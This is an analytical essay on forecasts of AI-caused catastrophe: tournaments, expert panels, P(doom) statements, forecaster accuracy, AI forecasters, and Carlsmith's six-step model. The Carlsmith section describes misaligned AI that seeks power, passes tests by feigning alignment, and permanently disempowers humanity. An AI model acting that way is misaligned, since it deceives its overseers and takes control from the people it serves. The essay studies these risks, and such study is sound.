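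By the end of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Individual answers varied far more than the group medians. Even excluding the few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers on extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

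Months of debate had barely reduced the gap between the groups, partly because the question was about 2100 and nothing that happened in 2022 could prove either group wrong. Each group also had grounds to discount the other. A superforecaster could point out that people often become experts on AI risk because they are already worried about it. About four in ten of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. An expert could reply that most superforecasters had never studied AI and had earned their reputation by forecasting elections and wars a year or so ahead.

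Sharing arguments also doesn't bring people to agreement if they start with different estimates. Suppose everyone who hears a new argument doubles the odds they give to extinction. Someone at 0.38% moves to about 0.76%, and someone at 3% moves to about 5.8%, which is still nearly eight times as high.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who started with the same beliefs can't go on disagreeing about a probability once each knows what the other concludes. The XPT's participants knew each other's conclusions, so by Aumann's theorem they must either have started with different beliefs or not have trusted each other to reason well. The organisers later paired sceptical and concerned forecasters to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question.

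### Rewarding forecasts that cannot resolve

The Brier score can't reward an honest forecast about 2100 this year, and it can never reward one about extinction. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring as a way around this, and the XPT used it. Forecasters score better the closer they come to predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say.

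In a simple version, two groups work separately on the same question. If a forecaster reports r and the other group's median is m, the penalty is (r − m)². Forecasts can therefore be scored as soon as the other group finishes, rather than in 2100.

Neither group can see the other's answer, so in theory each has to work out what a sensible person would conclude from the evidence. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. Karger and his colleagues found that, on questions that did resolve, people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people scored on the actual outcomes.

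The method works less well for someone with an unusual opinion. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. Reporting 20% brings an expected penalty of (0.20 − 0.01)², or about 0.036, while reporting 1% brings none. The forecaster therefore scores better by hiding the disagreement, even if the 20% comes from knowing something the others don't. To limit this problem, organisers can ask for a person's own belief separately from the prediction about others, as the XPT's organisers did, but then only the prediction is scored.

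Reciprocal scoring can make people think harder about extinction, but it can't show whether they are right. If everyone makes the same mistake, they can all score very well.

### Asking the same panel again

The organisation that ran the XPT now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters answers new questions in each wave, alongside members of the public. Using a standing panel makes it easier to tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. It also lets the organisers ask about near-term events and score the forecasts later.

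The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (about 830 million people) within five years. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

The panel forecast the chance of catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Under slow progress, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

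Under rapid progress, the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times higher, and the risks by 2050 and by 2100 are each five times higher. Panellists on both sides said faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would happen and lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

These LEAP forecasts are conditional, so an overall probability also depends on how likely each scenario is. Ignoring anything between slow and rapid progress, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% gets an overall probability of 4% for 2100. Someone who gives rapid progress 75% and slow progress 25% gets 8%, twice as high, from the same LEAP figures.

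The panel also put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100 under rapid progress, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some panellists objected that AI was becoming so involved in everything that it would be hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If they are right, the share may depend as much on how people assign blame as on how dangerous AI is. For example, panellists might disagree about whether a war in which both sides use AI to choose targets counts as an AI catastrophe.

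Forecasts for smaller disasters were much higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

In the XPT, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction, but LEAP's superforecasters are slightly more confident than its experts that AI will do serious harm. So their scepticism about extinction doesn't seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless. But most of this expected harm need not come from malevolent AI. Panellists most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, then from military systems, and less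 often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An error in a power grid's software would count towards the 62% even if no person or AI intended harm.

Misuse is easier to forecast because it already happens often enough to count. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These totals include crime that doesn't involve AI, so they measure AI misuse only indirectly, but anyone will be able to check them.

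The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this as restricting an initial release because the models were already out, though many people would have counted it.

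### Which figures can be compared

The main results are below. All the figures are medians except where the table gives a mean.

| Study | Event and threshold | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers (2024) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| XPT (2022) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
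| XPT (2022) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| LEAP (2026), experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| LEAP (2026), experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| LEAP (2026) | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
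| Delphi study (2025) | "Dangerous capabilities" lead to more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |

The XPT and LEAP both asked about AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, so their forecasts on that question are the most comparable. The XPT's experts put the chance at 12%, higher than LEAP's experts did even assuming rapid progress. The two studies recruited different people, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

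Experts in the Delphi study gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe within five years, while LEAP's gave between 0.08% and 1% for one by 2030. The estimates differ mostly because the studies define a catastrophe differently. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is about 830 times lower than LEAP's, and it also counts events that kill no one if they cost more than $100 billion. A bad enough cyberattack could cost that much.

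The best comparison is with LEAP's forecast of a smaller disaster, which also has a $100 billion threshold. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050, with a quarter of that by 2031, which implies roughly 16% by 2031. This is only an approximation because it multiplies two medians, but it is not far from the Delphi study's 21.5%. The events still differ, since LEAP's requires only 50 deaths and the Delphi study also counts harm to democracy or privacy. But most of the apparent disagreement between the two panels disappears when the thresholds are similar.

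The Delphi study's methods may also have pushed its numbers up. It reports means, which a few high answers can raise considerably. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the median is 2% but the mean is 9.8%. The answer format could have a similar effect. Psychologists have found that unsure people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are shown. With five levels of harm, an expert with no idea would put 20% on each, including catastrophe. Several of the panel's averages are close to 20%, which is consistent with this effect but doesn't establish it. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

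### Individual P(doom) statements

Surveys get less attention than individual researchers who state a P(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

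These estimates are not a reliable way to rank people from least to most worried. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year. But Williams's figure assumes that nobody intervenes, and he may think intervention is likely. Irving didn't give a time period, so his figure could fit almost any yearly risk.

The people who make such statements are also an unusual group. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the series in SMARTmania, reports that Palisade admits its sample isn't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and many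 of those who agreed work in safety teams. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people are seriously worried, but not of how common that worry is. Experts can also give precise-sounding numbers while claiming to know very little. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" in the same interview.

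### How figures change in retelling

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". Hinton had only agreed that the number was reasonable, and NDTV leaves out the caveat that nobody knows how to estimate it.

The Los Angeles Times summary that changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade" probably took the earlier date from Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had started the discussion. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Coxon's post, in which he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, so combining his date with Hubinger's probability, which was for a later date, creates a forecast that neither of them made. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* opens with extinction "within the decade", which could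 mean either period, and then correctly gives Hubinger's as 10 years.

NDTV also reports that the experts in the Delphi study gave a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years. The study has no such result, and the figure understates what the panel said. The study has separate probabilities for 24 risks, 18 of which are at least 10%. The chance that at least one of the risks causes a catastrophe can't be lower than the chance for the most probable one, so on the panel's averages it is at least 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but they overlap heavily, so the true figure would be lower.

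Researchers make these mistakes too. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT estimated "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century. That was only the experts' median. The superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants, gave a median about an eighth as high.

After a reader pointed out an error, LEAP's organisers corrected how they had described one result in their report and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. They had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, the same type of question used in reciprocal scoring. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The predicted share can be very different from the probability. If every panellist were certain that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 77% another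 one, the average answer would be 23%, but nobody would expect the rapid scenario to win.

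## How accurate these forecasters have been

Most of the probabilities in these studies concern dates still decades away. But some of the same people also made forecasts about the next few years, and many of those have now resolved. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Far fewer forecasts of harm have resolved, too few to show who is good at making them.

### The tournament's short-run questions

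The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results of the XPT, the 2022 persuasion tournament. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved, or 22%. They covered weapons and climate technology as well as AI. Both groups were surprised by four AI results, three of them scores on standard tests of language models:

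| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts did better, but not by much on the hardest question, the Olympiad. Their forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

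The experts' advantage disappears over the full set of resolved questions, where the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The questions were easy for these algorithms, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to trust a panel's median over one person's P(doom).

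Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture.

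Other XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Other forecasters did better on 2025. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its own readers and followers, to predict that year's AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for the top AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Their forecast was slightly too high for a programming test (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62%, against an actual 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach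 a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Three-quarters of these respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People who worry about AI can evidently forecast it well. But respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the survey doesn't show that people who expect it soonest understand AI best.

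The LEAP panel did worse on the same mathematics test, FrontierMath. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the forecasts that Todd and others made for the panel from August 2025. Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had expected a higher score, even though they forecast earlier and for a date a year sooner. LEAP's superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

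The forecasters' most striking miss may be on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

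Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and Todd expects that this could take several years. The 5% forecast was therefore probably wrong, though it would be a good forecast if someone found a fatal error. Either way, forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected that AI wouldn't solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

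Some people have overestimated AI too. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a forecast posted by Aidan McLau that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, which the same review grades as mostly false. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were generally slightly too optimistic. Their six-month forecasts tended to come true in six to 18 months.

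### How AI 2027 has held up

The best-known forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, AI systems automate AI research by the end of 2027, and in one of its two endings they kill everyone. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the forecast pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

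If that ratio held, an event that the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen about 49 months after publication, in mid-2029. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%, which would put the event between April 2028 and early 2029. Neither calculation shows that the event will happen, because the scenario could be right about the pace of improvement but wrong about its results.

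AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, and some of its choices affected the result. It had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, before an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that AI tools had slowed some of them down. AI Futures Project says its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. One author said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that they were unsure how to count this in the grading. The revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

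### Forecasts of harm

A forecast that AI will do well on a test says nothing directly about whether it will hurt anyone. Three predictions about damage are specific enough to check, at least roughly:

- In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI, including a rise in AI-generated propaganda. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the rise failed to materialise. Alexander also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is hardly a hostile judge.
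- In December 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted in Wired that 2023 would bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with one. The prediction came true, though it is much harder to establish that the chatbot caused his death.
- Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment by now. Todd reports that they have been right so far.

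The three forecasts were one false alarm, one correct warning and one correct forecast that little would happen. Only the propaganda forecast was about misuse, and none was about an AI system pursuing goals of its own. Three cases are too few to establish a track record, and these were picked after the event.

Other forecasts relate more closely to harm but still don't measure it. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models in 2025. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. It did, and Epoch AI thinks respondents had underestimated how much a model could help a novice. The rating is based on what OpenAI believes its model could do, so it can rise without anyone being hurt.

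Some better questions have not resolved yet. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a series on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, about the size of any AI-caused catastrophe before 2029. A disaster counts only if the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and was not following an authorised person's orders. These rules exclude some misuse but fit loss of control fairly well. Most of the markets had fewer than 15 traders when the post appeared, so their prices reflected little more than the opinions of a few enthusiasts.

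### Why forecasters underestimated AI

Forecasters may have been unlucky. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and AI capabilities tend to improve together, so one surprise can produce many wrong forecasts. If the four XPT outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500, which would make the experts look 65 times better. But if the four were one event, the chance of all of them could be as high as that of the least likely, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the experts would look less than four times better.

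A single correlated error explains the XPT results well but the later results less well. Forecasters on the LEAP panel had already seen AI beat the expectations of 2022 and could have adjusted, but they underestimated its progress again. So did those who gave a 5% chance to a Millennium Prize solution a year later. In partial defence, Todd writes that AI began improving faster in 2024 and that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. He made better forecasts once he accepted that it had.

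Another possibility is that good forecasting habits work badly in this field. A superforecaster usually starts from a base rate and adjusts it slightly for the specifics of the case. Astral Codex Ten suggests that reasoning from a big idea, usually the worse method, may work better for AI. People may also extend trends in the wrong way. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months predicts 10% two years after the first score, while someone who expects it to keep doubling predicts 32%. Todd says he made this mistake, and Epoch AI attributes part of the Cybench miss to respondents who didn't extrapolate the existing trend at all.

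Base rates can still be useful for forecasting AI. The speed of past improvement is itself a base rate, and in the XPT a simple algorithm that extended current trends beat individual forecasters, who gave the recent trend too little weight.

AI experts may also have known more than superforecasters about scaling laws, by which language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Someone who took these laws seriously in 2022 had reason to expect rapid gains, and the experts did give higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four XPT outcomes. But climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about carbon capture, and they were wrong, so some of the AI experts' success may have come from enthusiasm for their own field. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey also knew about AI, but they still placed a major mathematical discovery in the 2050s.

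The evidence best fits the explanation that forecasters misused base rates and that a real, hard-to-foresee acceleration in 2024 made their errors larger. Future forecasts can test this. If forecasters were only unlucky, they should err in both directions from now on, but if they keep giving too little weight to the trend, they will keep erring in the same direction for as long as it lasts.

### From capability to harm

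In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others. This is the strongest test available, but it is still weak because it used only 38 questions, many of them about subjects other than AI.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast underestimated what AI could do but overestimated the harm from propaganda. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. Forecasting harm takes a different skill from forecasting capabilities because harm also depends on facts such as who wants to cause it and how quickly others respond. There is also less data on harm, and Epoch AI gives this as the reason its 421 respondents predicted benchmark results better than AI's effects in the real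 world.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts expect a much higher risk if AI progress is rapid, so mistakes about capability still matter to a forecast of harm. By the experts' figures for 2030, someone who raises the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 50% because of AI's recent record should roughly triple their estimate of the overall risk. Superforecasters who were calm about AI because they expected it to improve slowly should therefore be somewhat less calm now. But this correction depends on LEAP's figures, which are themselves untested forecasts of harm.

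Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who doubt that extinction has a suitable reference class, go further in their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that these probabilities, unlike most forecasts that governments use, don't come from a validated method. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel and doesn't object to forecasting in general. They are right about the lack of validation, and the record of capability forecasts doesn't supply it. The same objection applies to confident claims that the risk is negligible.

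### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model with extra software that makes it search for evidence, split the question into parts and combine the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%.

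That agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. The Forecasting Research Institute measures accuracy with ForecastBench, which scores AI and human forecasts on questions whose answers later become known. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

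The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters last made predictions for the institute in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, though superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but both points are fair.

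AI systems may also be copying the market. ForecastBench can show a forecaster the current market price, and an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked how much the forecasters added to those prices. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An AI system may therefore be able to match superforecasters on these questions by doing little more than copying the price, but most questions about AI catastrophe have no active market to copy.

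AI systems have also beaten people in open competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours building it. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that summer at 15%.

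The cup's questions resolve within about four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, calls such wins closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters still led individual bots in its separate comparisons.

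AI forecasters seem to be weaker on conditional questions. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers there later told Alexander, who wrote about the problem in November 2026, that the systems had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. This weakness matters for AI risk because the most useful questions are conditional, such as whether a new law would make a disaster less likely.

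Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a law would have. If governments pass strict laws only after a frightening incident, disasters might be more common in futures with strict laws, even if the laws reduce the risk. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study such questions. Unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

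Like human forecasters, AI forecasters tend to underestimate AI. Alexander asked whether telling the system to assume fast progress would correct this. The researchers said this doesn't work, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began using AI forecasters to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) runs every week. Each of several leading models searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and AIRO publishes the median. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which launched it, gives the following figures for 10 September. AIRO's question is whether AI will be the direct cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's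 population, and LEAP's experts had answered a similar question in May and June:

| Deadline | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Tim Harford wrote in the Financial Times on 23 September that AIRO's figure for 2050 was less than 5%. AIRO's forecasts change from week to week, which may explain the difference.

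The forecasts imply that the danger will grow quickly. After the first year, about 0.46 percentage points of risk remain for the 3.3 years to the end of 2030. That is roughly 0.14 points a year, 14 times the risk for the next 12 months. A year without such a threat would therefore be almost no evidence of whether AIRO is right.

The four models behind AIRO's median also disagree widely, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes, so four of them provide less evidence than four independent experts would. They also have access to the human forecasts that AIRO is supposed to supplement.

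Success on ForecastBench doesn't show that AIRO is calibrated for rare disasters. About one in 213 events with a true probability of 0.47% happens, so it would take hundreds of separate questions to tell whether 0.47% was too high or too low. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved so far had the shortest horizons. AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, including those from misaligned AI, which can provide earlier feedback.

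AIRO's conditional forecasts deserve the most caution, given how AI systems have done on such questions. The forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%, on the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had predicted. An increase is plausible and agrees with LEAP, but nobody has tested whether its size is right.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work led to superforecasting, ran a long project called Expert Political Judgment that mostly asked about the near future. *Long range subjective probability* explains that the project produced no direct evidence about whether forecasts beyond three to five years are futile, though the common claim that experts can't see more than a few years ahead is often credited to Tetlock. The project also included a few questions with horizons of up to a century, and those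 with a 25-year horizon have now resolved.

Tetlock and his colleagues asked for forecasts about things that change slowly, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Nobody could have named the president of the United States 25 years in advance, so a question like that would have made all long-range forecasting look hopeless. The commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* notes that the participants made their forecasts in 1988 and 1997.

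The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, or area under the curve. For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired them than to a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons over 25 years and generalists scored 0.89, and the specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. Border changes were harder to forecast, with an AUC of only 0.86 even over five years.

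These scores are high, and they show that some events can be predicted decades ahead. The paper suggests that most of the questions were easy, that the participants were unusually good, or both. In 1997, for example, anyone who followed the subject would have thought North Korea more likely than Portugal to build a nuclear weapon.

AI is much harder to forecast because it changes quickly, as the failed forecasts of the past four years show. Astral Codex Ten adds that the study covers only human forecasters, so it isn't evidence that AIRO's figures for 2050 are accurate. Testing long-range forecasts of AI directly would take at least a decade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* identifies this delay as the main obstacle to research on long-range forecasting.

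The AUC also measures only whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. If every forecaster had divided all their probabilities by ten, the scores would have been the same. The dispute over AI extinction is about how large the probability is, so even a perfect AUC on other questions wouldn't show whether to believe the XPT's superforecasters or its experts.

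## Building a probability from a chain of causes

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% or 0.38% rarely shows how they arrived at the number, so it is hard to tell what the forecasters disagree about. Decomposition makes the reasoning visible. The forecaster lists the steps that lead to the disaster, estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies. For three steps:

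P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula is exact, so any error comes from the estimates or from the choice of steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that misaligned AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument does not include misuse.

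Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He worries that because power is useful for almost any goal, a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek it. He contrasts this with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop anyone from doing so.

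| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
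| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI since then, so a reader today may well choose a higher number. Raising it to 95% and leaving the other numbers unchanged gives a product of 7.5%.

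He thinks people will want APS systems because planning helps with many tasks. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools do those tasks just as well.

Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment balances two considerations. Developers train systems to behave well on some measurable test without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But he expects testing to catch many problems, and companies to fear lawsuits, regulation and public anger if they release something dangerous. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being released and nobody noticed the deception.

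A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, so this step requires that people respond to them inadequately. He still gives it 65%, because once dangerous systems are tempting to use, he expects the less responsible developers to use them and pressure the rest. He gives the next step only 40% because that much damage is still far from humanity losing power altogether. He admits he hasn't thought much about the final 95%.

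The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he changed his mind about.

### How sensitive the result is

Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's estimates, with the last capped at 100%, gives:

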